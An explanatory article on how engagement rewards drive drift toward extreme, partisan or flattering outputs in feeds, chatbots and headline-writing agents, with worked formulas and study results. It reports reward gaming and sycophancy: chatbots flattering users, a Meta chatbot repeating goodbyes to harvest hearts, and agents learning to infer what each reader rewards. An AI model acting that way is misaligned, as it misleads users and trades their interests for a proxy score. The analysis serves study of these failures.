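# Drift Toward Extreme Outputs in AI Systems Rewarded by Engagement or Revenue

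## How an engagement reward feeds back into an AI system's outputs

Companies that run recommender systems, chatbots and automated writing agents record how audiences respond to the outputs, including clicks, replies, thumbs-up, time spent and purchases. Many then adjust the system using an *engagement reward*, a training or ranking signal computed from these responses. The adjusted system's outputs draw new reactions, which are used to adjust it again, so a slight audience preference can affect the system repeatedly. *Drift* is a sustained change in the distribution of a system's outputs across updates, as opposed to random variation. The worry is that engagement rewards cause drift toward extremes, in which outputs grow steadily more partisan, sensational, flattering or deceptive although nobody chose that direction.

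A *policy*, the rule or model that chooses outputs, produces a batch of outputs, and people react to some of them. A formula or a second model turns the reactions into a reward, an update makes high-reward outputs more likely, and the changed policy produces the next batch. The reward is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the operator wants, such as satisfied users. No step depends on how extreme an output is, so outputs become more extreme only if more extreme material earns more reward and the policy can find or write more of it.

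### A ranker that selects posts

The "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, contains such a loop even though the ranker writes nothing. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the feed through the code that the company published in 2025. When a user opens the app, the software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, predicts how this user will react to each, removes unsuitable ones, and mixes the best-scoring posts with advertisements. The score is a sum:

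S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction, and each w is a coefficient that the platform sets. In the notes to its May release of the code, X (2026) lists fifteen predicted reactions, from likes and replies to time spent on a post. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative coefficients.

Changing the coefficients can reverse the order of two posts. Li and Gao (2026) report in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the 2023 version counted a predicted reply at 13.5, a repost at 1.0 and a like at 0.5. The values that X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. In a hypothetical case, a provocative post has a 2% chance of a reply and a 3% chance of a like, while an agreeable post has a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 20% chance of a like. Counting only those two reactions, the 2023 coefficients give the provocative post 0.285 and the agreeable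 one 0.168. With the reply at 5.0 and the like unchanged, the scores are 0.115 and 0.125, so the agreeable post ranks higher. Outsiders can seldom calculate these scores for the live system. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where the 2025 code depended on a model, service, list or value that X had not released, and the ranking and filtering components were among the hardest to inspect.

If a user replies angrily to a few provocative posts, those replies join the history the model uses to make predictions. The predicted chance of a reply to similar posts then rises, and those posts move up the feed. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes how reactions also affect recommendations more slowly, when logged reactions become training data for later versions of a recommender. These logs are always incomplete, because people can react only to what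 the ranker has shown them.

### A chatbot trained on reactions

A chatbot writes its own outputs, so feedback changes them through training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the scores on people's judgements (see Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for a book-length introduction). People cannot score every answer generated during training, so developers first train a *reward model*. Annotators typically compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. It then scores the chatbot's answers during training.

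The reward model makes mistakes, and a policy that maximises its score alone may end up exploiting them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual precaution, a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, which is often the chatbot as it stood before this stage of training. The quantity to maximise becomes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where the KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's probabilities lie from the reference model's, and β sets the price of distance. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model incurs a penalty of about 2.3β. The penalty is the same whether the answer moved toward accuracy or toward flattery.

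Engagement enters the reward when users' reactions replace annotators' comparisons. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this with the Meta AI chatbot, whose users attach a heart to about 0.1% of messages. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then trained versions of the chatbot against it alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They compared the versions in an A/B test, a randomised comparison on live users. The version trained with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, or roughly 0.128% of messages.

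The share of the chatbot's messages containing "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. Goodbyes increased because people tend to leave a heart when they end a conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. In some cases the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. A KL penalty was applied throughout training.

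According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots, thumbs-up, too, typically come at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and a model trained to predict them inherits that bias. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew, was also too flattering. The Meta test shows that a reaction button can change a deployed chatbot's manner, but it covers only one round of feedback. Meta trained a new model on reactions to earlier models, and the test ended with users' reactions to the new one. Theory or longer records would be needed to tell whether the farewells would have multiplied over further rounds.

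### An agent that writes headlines

Suppose an AI agent writes headlines in two styles, sharp and mild, over many rounds. Readers click a sharp headline 5% of the time and a mild one 4%, and at the start 10% of the agent's headlines are sharp. After each round, its operator retrains it on the headlines that drew clicks, so that the share of sharp headlines in the next round equals their share of the clicks in this one.

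Suppose 1,000 headlines are each shown once, and the 100 sharp ones get 5 clicks while the 900 mild ones get 36. Sharp headlines get 5 of the 41 clicks, so they make up 12.2% of the next round. This raises the odds of a sharp headline from 1:9 to 1.25:9. At these click rates, 5% for sharp headlines and 4% for mild ones, every later round multiplies the odds by 1.25 again.

| Rounds of retraining | Share of sharp headlines | Overall click rate |
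|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4.10% |
| 1 | 12% | 4.12% |
| 5 | 25% | 4.25% |
| 10 | 51% | 4.51% |
| 20 | 91% | 4.91% |

Over ten rounds, the click rate rises by a tenth, while sharp headlines go from rare to the majority. An operator who watches the click rate would notice little of this shift.

The example is a special case of a known result. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proved that repeated retraining on outputs that people selected maximises the expected reward implied by their selections, even though the training procedure contains no explicit reward. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, write one round as

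next share of x = current share of x × H(x)

where H(x) is the factor by which selection amplifies an output x. It depends on how many candidates people choose among. When they choose from a very large number, the odds between two styles multiply by a constant, as in the headline example. With only two candidates at a time, and readers who pick the sharp one over the mild one five times in nine (the same 1.25 preference), the multiplier drops to about 1.11. Sharp headlines then reach about a quarter of the output after ten rounds instead of half.

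Wei and colleagues also shift users' preferences slightly toward the average output after every round. Their theory predicts that if the model trains only on its own selected outputs, any output with a large enough head start, both in the model and in users' tastes, eventually takes over completely. The winner could just as well be the mild headline, because whether it is extreme depends on the audience and the starting point. Their experiments used small image generators and GPT-2, an early language model, rather than a live service.

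Several of the example's assumptions could fail in practice. Readers may tire of sharp headlines, and if the click rate on them fell to 4%, the growth would stop. Operators may also add other material to the training data, and Wei and colleagues prove that a large enough fixed share of it leads to a single stable mix. But the example may also understate the drift, because its table includes only two styles, and a real language model can write a headline sharper than any it has written before.

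### Adaptation with and without changes to the model's weights

The headline agent could have reached the same 51% without training. Its operator could store old headlines with their click counts and put the most successful ones in the agent's instructions before it writes the next. This would change the outputs but not the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training sets. X's feed adapts partly in this way, since its ranking model takes a user's recent reactions as input. A platform can also reorder every feed without retraining by editing a coefficient in the scoring formula.

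The way to stop drift depends on how the reward affects the system's outputs. Freezing a model's weights doesn't stop its memory from accumulating provocative outputs that earned a reward, but deleting that memory removes its influence at once. A change to the weights lasts until someone retrains the model or restores an older version, and it can also affect outputs on subjects that received no feedback.

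*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) measured how far feedback from different audiences can push copies of the same language model apart. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on synthetic feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and another on feedback from 90% Republicans. The two copies chose different answers on 41% of unseen survey questions that divide the parties, and on about 40% when the questions came from a policy area withheld from training. Random variation in training may account for some of the disagreement, but the average direction of the disagreement matched the feedback in every run. Copies of a larger model, Mistral-7B, diverged on 12% of the unseen questions, and among withheld policy areas, the shift carried over reliably only to economic and welfare policy.

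More feedback of the same kind also widened the gap. In a single run with an even smaller model, raising the number of synthetic users per question from 10 to 50 increased disagreement from 21% to 33%, although the users' preferences were no stronger. The feedback in all these tests came from survey data, and the full cycle, in which users choose a model and then reshape it, was only simulated.

Training can make a model's answers depend on what its context says about the user. In an exploratory run, Törnberg and colleagues trained Mistral on balanced feedback in which every example named the user's party. The model then answered 19–24% of test questions differently depending on whether the label was Democratic or Republican. A test that never mentions the user's politics would miss such a change.

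### Outputs, users' beliefs and other people's material

So far, "drift" has referred to changes in the system's output. Its users' beliefs may also become more extreme, and so may the posts, videos or articles that other producers supply. Writers on the subject often conflate these three kinds of drift, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

In a toy model from De Pasquale and colleagues, users' opinions become more extreme even though the recommender's outputs don't. Each opinion is a number between 0 and 1. In every round, the recommender shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else, and each opinion moves a fixed fraction of the way toward the content shown. If that fraction is one tenth, ten rounds of the same content move one user from 0.55 to 0.84 and another from 0.45 to 0.16.

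Users' opinions shift in the model because it assumes that exposure changes opinion, and field evidence for that assumption is mixed. Li and Gao cite a 2023 Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, in which reducing like-minded content in the feed did not measurably change attitudes. Because that result concerns users' beliefs, it doesn't show whether the feed itself had become more partisan. In an experiment on X that examined the feed's outputs, ranking amplified divisive content.

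The supply of content can change while the ranker stays fixed. De Pasquale and colleagues note that creators move toward formats known to draw engagement, such as emotionally charged or sensational material. Revenue sharing adds to this incentive. According to *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026), X shares revenue with creators, and by July 2026 it was using its AI system Grok to remove accounts from the programme for soliciting engagement. If publishers double the proportion of sharp headlines among the candidates, a ranker with an unchanged rule will probably show more of them. Someone who measures only the finished feed will then record a drift that no change to the ranker caused.

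### Where revenue enters the loop

Most of these systems exist to earn money, but money is rarely the reward itself. A feed that sells advertising earns more when people look at more of it, so engagement is a natural stand-in. Sales and renewals are also awkward training signals because they are infrequent, come late, and follow many outputs. A subscriber may read hundreds of chatbot answers between two monthly payments, and the payment cannot be traced to particular answers. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals such as retention (whether users come back) can be much harder to model than reactions. De Pasquale and colleagues report the same difficulty for recommenders.

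Companies therefore look for a quick reaction that correlates with the slow outcome. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users whose rate of giving them was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is a correlation between users, and it may arise because cheerful people are more likely both to give hearts and to come back. If so, a chatbot that gets more hearts would not necessarily keep users longer.

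Revenue can serve directly as the reward when each transaction can be tied to a specific item. A subscription service could reward renewals or upgrades, with the delays just described. An online shop can use revenue more directly, because each purchase provides both income and training data. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) modelled a shop that periodically retrains its recommender on purchases. Individual customers, mainly the medium and heavy buyers, came to buy a wider range of goods, but total demand became concentrated on fewer items under most of the recommenders tested. This concentration is also a feedback effect, but the items that sell most need not be extreme.

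## Judging whether a reward will push outputs toward extremes

A shop that sells mostly phone chargers and a feed that fills with insults can run the same loop. They differ in what their audiences reward, and an operator can learn a good deal about that before launch. *Extremity* here means an output's position on a stated scale, such as partisanship, hostility or flattery, measured from a stated reference point. The operator should ask:

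- Does the reward rise as outputs become more extreme?
- If so, does it peak somewhere and then fall?
- Whose reactions supply the reward?
- Does the next round's data depend on this round's outputs?

### One update, then many

In a simple case, the penalty formula from chatbot training gives the size of the drift exactly. With p for the policy, q for the reference model, r for the reward and b for the strength of the penalty (β in the earlier formula), training maximises

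average of r − b × KL(p ‖ q)

The KL divergence is the average of log(p/q) over the policy's outputs. The whole expression therefore equals −b times the average of log(p / (q × exp(r/b))). Apart from a constant, this is −b times the KL divergence between p and the distribution proportional to q × exp(r/b). A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is

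p(x) ∝ q(x) × exp(r(x)/b)

At the optimum, each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The headline agent's multiplier of 1.25 is the factor for sharp headlines divided by the factor for mild ones. Real training runs only approximate this optimum.

Suppose the extremity e of the reference model's outputs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward is a·e. The normal density is proportional to exp(−e²/2). Multiplying it by exp(ae/b) and completing the square gives another normal density, with variance 1 and mean a/b. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, one update moves the mean by 0.2 standard deviations. Even a shift this small can sharply raise the *tail rate*, the share of outputs beyond a fixed extremity threshold.

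Repeating the training with the same reference and reward gives the same optimum, a/b. If an operator instead resets the reference to the newest version before each round, the factor exp(ae/b) applies again every time, and the mean after T rounds is Ta/b, which grows without limit. This drift is hard to see from the penalty. In the example, each round moves the policy only 0.02 nats from its latest reference, but after ten rounds it is 2 nats from the original, a hundred times as far.

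Now suppose the audience tires of very strong material, and the reward is a·e − c·e²/2. It rises at first, peaks at e = a/c, and then falls. After T rounds with a moving reference, the exponent is

−e²/2 + T(ae − ce²/2)/b

Collecting the terms in e gives a normal curve with mean Ta/(b + Tc) and variance b/(b + Tc). As T grows, the mean approaches a/c, where the audience's taste peaks, and the outputs cluster around that point. With a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.05, the peak is at 2.

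| Rounds | Mean if the reward keeps rising | Mean if the reward peaks at 2 | Standard deviation with the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 1.33 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 10.00 | 1.67 | 0.41 |

The two cases look almost alike after one round, so they would be hard to tell apart with an A/B test of a single update. A system whose reward has a peak can still be unsafe. A mean of 2 is more extreme than about 98% of the reference model's original outputs, and the operator might never have chosen that level. If a is negative, the same formulas describe drift toward milder material.

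Few real scales are normal and few rewards follow a simple curve, but for any distribution, a small update moves mean extremity by roughly the covariance between extremity and reward among the reference model's outputs, divided by b. An operator can estimate this before training by sampling outputs, scoring their extremity, and computing the reward for each. The estimate needs to use the same reward as training, including its errors. If a reward model overrates flattery, for example, training will increase flattery even toward users who dislike it. The estimate is also limited to the range of extremity in the sample. On a normal scale, a sample of 1,000 outputs contains only one or two that are more than three standard deviations above the mean, far too few to show whether the reward keeps rising at that extreme.

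### How much more engagement stronger material earns

One way to measure how engagement changes as material gets more extreme on live platforms is to hide the more extreme material. An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, describes an experiment that its author ran with George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jesse McCrosky and Mateusz Stalinski. In the summer of 2022, 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid posts and comments from a randomly chosen group of these users if an algorithm predicted that at least two in ten people would find the content rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

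On Facebook, people in that group spent about 9% less time per day and saw and clicked fewer advertisements. An index of several engagement measures fell by 0.054 standard deviations across the three platforms, with the largest effect on Facebook and the smallest on YouTube. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 participants, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. So toxicity does increase engagement, at least on average. But the field experiment only compared feeds with and without toxic posts, so it doesn't show whether engagement keeps rising as posts become more toxic.

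The researchers also looked for the loop by checking whether the platforms' rankers would learn from users who had stopped reacting to toxic posts because the extension hid them. Throughout the experiment, the rankers selected about as much toxic material for these users as for the control group. Six weeks may have been too short, or the rankers may have relied on other signals. Either way, a positive slope in engagement did not visibly change what the rankers selected.

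For unreliable news the slope is smaller but more uniform. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) analysed over ten million posts linking to news sites, shared in January 2024 on seven platforms including X, Bluesky, Truth Social and LinkedIn. They compared each user's posts with that user's other posts, so the popularity of an account cannot explain the result. Posts linking to the lowest-quality sites drew about 7% more likes and reshares than posts linking to the highest-quality ones. The direction was the same on all seven platforms, including Mastodon, which doesn't rank by engagement, so users' own preferences are a likelier cause than ranking. Still, the study is observational and rates whole sites, so some of the difference could come from the subjects or tone of the articles people chose to share.

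Even a slope this small can matter when a system learns from it repeatedly. With both quantities in standard deviations, engagement rose by 0.011 for each unit that quality fell. Suppose an operator trained a writing agent on a reward with that slope, set b at 0.1, and reset the reference every round. Mean quality would fall by 0.11 standard deviations a round, or 1.1 after ten rounds. High-quality sites collected far more engagement in total because people share them much more often, but the update depends on the reward per output.

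The researchers had view counts only for X, where low-quality posts also tended to get more views. This association was only a fifth as strong as the one between low quality and engagement, so the extra engagement did not bring a proportional increase in views. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that X's ranker may limit the reach of such posts, or that the people who reshare them may have few followers.

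In 2018, Facebook made the stronger claim that engagement rises as a post nears the limit of what the rules permit, wherever the company sets that limit. If this holds generally, the reward is highest at the limit, and a stricter rule would only move the point toward which outputs drift. But this is a company's description of its own research, and it gives outsiders no figure for how steeply engagement rises.

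On other scales, the reward stays flat or falls as content becomes more extreme. Mosleh and colleagues found no overall relationship between a news site's political lean and engagement. Partisan sites outperformed neutral ones on right-leaning platforms, but neutral sites did as well or better on left-leaning platforms. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) measured how often different recommenders suggested items with content warnings, such as gore or pornography, relative to each user's own history. In both datasets, a personalised recommender amplified such items least, suggesting fewer of them than the user's history contained. Recommending the most popular items, or random ones, brought up more. This counts against the assumption that personalisation always favours the strongest material. However, the measure covers lists of 100 recommendations,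 so it doesn't show what repeated retraining would do, and gory material is not extreme in the way that a hostile post is.

An average slope of zero can also result from two steep slopes in opposite directions. The flat result for political lean combined platforms where conservative news earned more engagement with platforms where liberal news did. A system that adapts to each audience could drift right for one and left for the other while its overall average stayed in the centre. Judging the reward therefore requires estimating the covariance within each audience as well as across all of them.

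A chatbot or writing agent trained on such a divided audience might learn a separate habit for each group. It might also learn a general strategy of inferring what the current reader will reward and writing that. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to let researchers test arguments about how traits spread, most of which have so far been qualitative.

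The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives some reason to expect agents to learn the general strategy of reasoning about how to obtain reward, rather than behaviours that earn reward without such reasoning. In the toy model, sufficiently diverse training can make this reasoning dominant even if it is rare at the start. For each tenfold drop in its starting rate, the diversity needed grows by about the same factor. The toy model is not specifically about engagement, but applied to engagement it suggests that an agent trained on many audiences is more likely to learn to read its audience than an agent trained on one. Mistral's response to party labels is a simple case of outputs that depend on who is reading.

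### Who supplies the reward

Outputs can become more extreme even when most users prefer moderate ones, because some users react more often than others. Suppose 80% of users like outputs at extremity 0 best, 20% like outputs at 2 best, and every user's approval falls off at the same rate on either side of their favourite. If all users react equally often, the combined reward peaks at the average favourite, 0.4. If the 20% react three times as often as the others, they supply three sevenths of the reactions, and the peak moves to about 0.86. Under the formula for a peaked reward, the system then settles more than twice as far out, even though no user's taste has changed.

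D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested this mechanism on people in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. They first showed 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of ten articles about a single event, from outlets ranging from far left to far right. Each participant picked one article to read, then said whether they would like or share it on social media. Readers at the left extreme said yes about 50% of the time and readers at the right extreme about 47%, compared with 30–40% for moderates and centrists. Readers also favoured articles that matched their own position, and slightly favoured those near the top of the list.

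The researchers then built a ranking that readers' choices could change. A click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a like or share adds a further η, the engagement reward. A second parameter, λ, sets the degree of personalisation. The left, the centre and the right each have their own ranking, and a click from outside the group counts only 1 − λ. Everyone therefore sees the same list when λ is 0, and clicks from the other two groups have no effect on a group's ranking when λ is 1.

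At η = 100, a click from someone who likes or shares half of what they read adds 51 points on average, compared with 36 for a click from someone who does so 35% of the time. Each click from the first reader therefore has 1.4 times the influence of a click from the second.

In the main experiment, 1,534 participants used rankings that changed as people used them. Half of the rankings counted only clicks and were not personalised (λ = 0, η = 0), and the other half combined full personalisation with a large engagement reward (λ = 1, η = 100). Each setting had three independent rankings on each of four topics: gender policy, vaccination, immigration and climate change. About 250 people used each ranking, one after another.

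| Outlet's position | Average rank, shared list | Average rank, left-leaning readers' list | Average rank, right-leaning readers' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme left | 6.0 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| Moderate left | 4.7 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Centre | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Moderate right | 6.7 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| Extreme right | 7.7 | 8.7 | 3.2 |

Centrist articles ranked highest on the shared list. With personalisation and the engagement reward, extreme-right articles ranked highest for right-leaning readers, while moderate-left articles stayed slightly ahead of extreme ones for left-leaning readers. Both groups clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, and these clicks mostly replaced clicks on centrist articles. Centrist readers' clicks did not change significantly. On every topic, the articles readers clicked became more extreme on average, though not significantly for climate change.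 The gap between what left- and right-leaning readers clicked widened on every topic except gender policy.

D'Ignazi and colleagues had also simulated the experiment, giving 250 artificial readers the habits they had measured in the first study. The simulated and human click distributions correlated at 0.97, but much of the pattern is left-leaning readers clicking left-leaning articles, a tendency the researchers had put into the simulation. For the summary measures of extremism and polarisation, the correlation was 0.88 across eight combinations of topic and setting. The simulation was therefore a good guide to which topics would respond most, which is the kind of forecast an operator needs.

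The human experiment changed λ and η only together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the effect. In the simulations, raising either one increased both measures, and personalisation had the larger influence on polarisation. The statistics are also weak because clicks within a ranking depend on earlier clicks, and three rankings per topic and setting are too few to test with each ranking as a single observation. Grouping the clicks into blocks of 10 to 50 gave the same pattern of significant results. The participants were paid volunteers who reported what they would do, and they could give each article at most one like or share.

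In the simulations, both measures levelled off after 200 to 300 interactions. The ranker could only reorder ten fixed articles, so it could do no more than put the most extreme one first. An agent that writes its own material doesn't have this limit. D'Ignazi and colleagues interpret Facebook's 2018 "Meaningful Social Interactions" update, which gave more weight to comments, shares and reactions, as an increase in both η and λ, although their experiment does not test what happened at Facebook.

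The mix of people who react can also shift over time. In an example from De Pasquale and colleagues, a platform starts with 495 users from one group and 505 from another. In each round, it recommends something to 40% of the first group and 50% of the second. Each user who gets no recommendation quits and is replaced by a newcomer, who is more likely to come from the larger group. The second group gradually takes over. If moderate users leave a feed that has grown too sharp, the remaining audience will reward sharper material, and the point where reward peaks will move further toward the extreme.

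### When the loop runs away

The reward pushes a system's outputs once if the operator trains it once on a fixed log of reactions, but it pushes them again each round if the system keeps training on reactions to its latest outputs. By each new round, the outputs may also have changed what the audience wants, which the calculations above don't include.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out when it leads to runaway change. They model a user's interest in an item, or a category of items, that a recommender keeps showing. This is drift in the user, and the interest could be in gardening as easily as in conspiracy theories. In the simplest version,

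next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + d

where k measures how strongly interest feeds on itself and d is a constant push. If k lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −d/k. With k = −0.1 and d = 0.2, for example, it settles at 2. If k is positive, interest grows exponentially: with k = 0.1 and the same d, an interest of 1 reaches about 5.8 after ten rounds. Below −2, it swings from one side to the other, further each time. When k is exactly 0, it moves by d every round.

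The last case matches the policy whose mean moves by a/b every round. Jiang and colleagues regard it as practically impossible, since any real feedback would make k at least slightly positive or negative. The same objection applies to an exactly linear reward, so an operator needs to know whether the reward's slope weakens or steepens as the system moves outward. The system can settle if the slope weakens, but each step will be larger than the one before if the slope steepens because the audience has grown used to the last round's material and wants something stronger.

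The more general results allow for chance. Suppose interest always has a chance of rising when it is at or above some level, and a chance of falling when it is at or below that level. Then interest will eventually pass any bound, although it may come back. If each change in interest is also limited in size and, far enough out, the average change is outward by more than some fixed amount, interest goes to one extreme and does not come back. These conditions are mild, but an operator cannot check them directly because it can see only reactions, not interest.

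Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user whose interest in an item rises after a click and falls when the user ignores it. They tested five recommenders, each choosing five items at a time from a pool of 100. The user's interests grew more extreme under all five, most slowly under the one that chose at random. They changed fastest under recommenders with perfect knowledge of the user, so a more accurate prediction model can make the problem worse. Adding a little randomness to one of these recommenders sped up the drift, because it showed the user items whose appeal grew faster. Only larger amounts of randomness slowed it.

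Randomness looks more helpful in the toy model from De Pasquale and colleagues, where aligned recommendations drive opinions to 0 or 1. If one recommendation in five is random, a user who would have ended at 1 averages about 0.9. In their simulations, more random content reduced both polarisation and engagement. The two models give different results because they assume different responses to exposure. In De Pasquale's, moderate content pulls an opinion back toward the middle, whereas in Jiang's, interest in anything shown often enough keeps rising or keeps falling.

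Jiang and colleagues also tested a steady supply of new items, which lets a recommender limit how often it shows any one of them. When the pool grew at a constant rate, three of the five recommenders no longer produced runaway drift, but the two with perfect knowledge of the user still did. The protection also depends on what counts as an item. If an item is a category, such as angry political posts, new posts don't add categories, and the recommender can keep showing the same one.

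## Measuring how extreme the outputs are

The calculations so far treated an output's extremity as a known number. An operator has to measure it, and the result depends on five choices: the scale, the reference point, the sample of prompts or users, the labeller that scores each output, and the statistic that summarises the scores. A poor choice in any of these can hide real drift or make drift appear where there is none.

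### The scale

A useful scale is narrow enough that two people given its definition would score most outputs alike. "Political bias" is too broad to score this consistently. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) splits it into five axes: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the slant of the user's question, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. Rewarding a chatbot for engagement might make it amplify users' slant more and refuse less often, and a single combined score could fail to show either change.

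Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their interests, also has several components. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), developed with human raters, separates uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Not all of these put users off, so an engagement reward could increase one while reducing another.

Measuring extremeness with a scale built for something else is risky. For almost a decade, researchers measured toxicity with Perspective API, a free classifier from Google. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. Some papers used its toxicity score to measure political incivility, but on tweets by members of Congress, the score's F1 against human coding of incivility never exceeded 0.33. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) The score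 also reflects how confident the classifier is that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is, so the average score can rise because outputs have become more obviously rude, even if they are no more vicious.

One objection is that "extreme" is a political judgement, so measuring extremity just enforces the measurer's idea of the centre. This is partly right. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition, and *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that the bias researchers measure in language models depends on the instrument they use.

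It is best to report results on several named scales side by side, without using the word "extreme." Readers can check a claim such as "the share of answers that give only one party's case rose from 2% to 7%" even if they welcome the change. Someone still has to choose the scales, though, and readers may dispute the choice. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) measures how often language models endorse right-wing authoritarianism, a concept from social psychology that combines aggression approved by authorities, submission to authority, and conventionalism, or commitment to traditional norms. The paper distinguishes this concept from party-political conservatism, but a conservative reader could still object to counting conventionalism toward the score. Separate results for the three components let that reader set conventionalism aside. An operator should also choose the scales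 before seeing any results, because otherwise it could publish only those that showed no change.

### The reference point

If an operator rescales its scores every month so that the current outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the mean will always be 0, however far the outputs have moved. A report on "the most hostile 1% of posts" has a similar defect because that group is always 1% of posts.

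Centring the scale on public opinion causes a different problem, because the centre can move. If a system's outputs stay at 1.0 while average opinion moves from 0 to 0.6, the distance between them falls to 0.4, and an unchanged system appears to have moderated. If both move by 0.6, a real drift registers as zero. A system with enough users to influence opinion could even move the centre of the scale itself. Comparisons with the public are still useful as a second measure. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested chatbots with both the Political Compass, which places answers on two dimensions, and a Pew Research quiz that compares them with the wider population.

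Measuring drift requires a fixed reference, such as a dated body of text. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) scored Reddit comments by how closely their wording resembled speeches in the 2021 Congressional Record. That record won't change, but slogans coined later don't affect the score. Einwiller and colleagues set zero at a hypothetical respondent who rejects every authoritarian statement. For an operator, the most direct choice is an archive of its own outputs from before it introduced the engagement reward. Extremity is then the distance from the archive's mean, measured in the archive's standard deviations, as in the earlier calculation with a reference model.

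A fixed reference isn't necessarily neutral, and judge models (language models that label or score other systems' outputs) don't provide a neutral one either. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three judge models on a left-leaning answer, a right-leaning answer and a balanced one. The judges clearly separated the answers but did not place the balanced one at the centre. Similarly, in OpenAI's evaluation, even the answers that the company wrote as models of objectivity don't score zero. Operators can score a few answers like these as controls with every batch and measure other outputs relative to them, which would also reveal a change in the judge.

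### The sample of prompts or users

OpenAI's results show how much measured bias depends on the sample. Its test set has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with the questions on each topic written from five political perspectives and some made deliberately provocative. Its models showed moderate bias on the emotionally charged questions. When OpenAI applied the same method to real ChatGPT traffic, it estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of bias. Both findings can be true because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, for example, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones.

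An operator needs to sample outputs from both a fixed set of prompts and live traffic. The fixed prompts allow a fair comparison between versions. Live traffic shows what users receive, but its score can change just because users ask about different things.

Questionnaires are a poor substitute for realistic prompts. Across 14 models, Einwiller and colleagues found essentially no correlation (0.01) between authoritarian answers to agree-or-disagree items and authoritarian content in realistic writing tasks. When the models answered the same items in their own words, the correlation was 0.65, though with so few models the 95% interval ran from 0.02 to 0.91. Prompts should also include the information about the user that the system normally has. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that interaction context often makes models more sycophantic, an effect that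 tests in blank conversations would miss.

For a ranker, the sample should consist of what users saw, since a hostile post that nobody sees does little harm. The result also depends on whether researchers sample comments or authors. In the Reddit study, 59% of authors were politically neutral, but they wrote only 18% of the comments, so a random sample of comments would make the forum look far more partisan than a random sample of authors.

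Detecting a change in how often rare outputs occur requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level, an operator needs about 2,300 outputs from each version, even if the labeller makes no mistakes.

### Human raters, trained classifiers and judge models

Researchers check trained classifiers and judge models against human ratings, but these ratings are slow to collect and the raters disagree. A trained classifier is a smaller model built for a single scale, and it needs little enough compute to run on every output. A judge model follows written instructions, so an operator can apply it to a new scale within a day. How well classifiers and judge models agree with human raters varies a good deal with the scale and the material.

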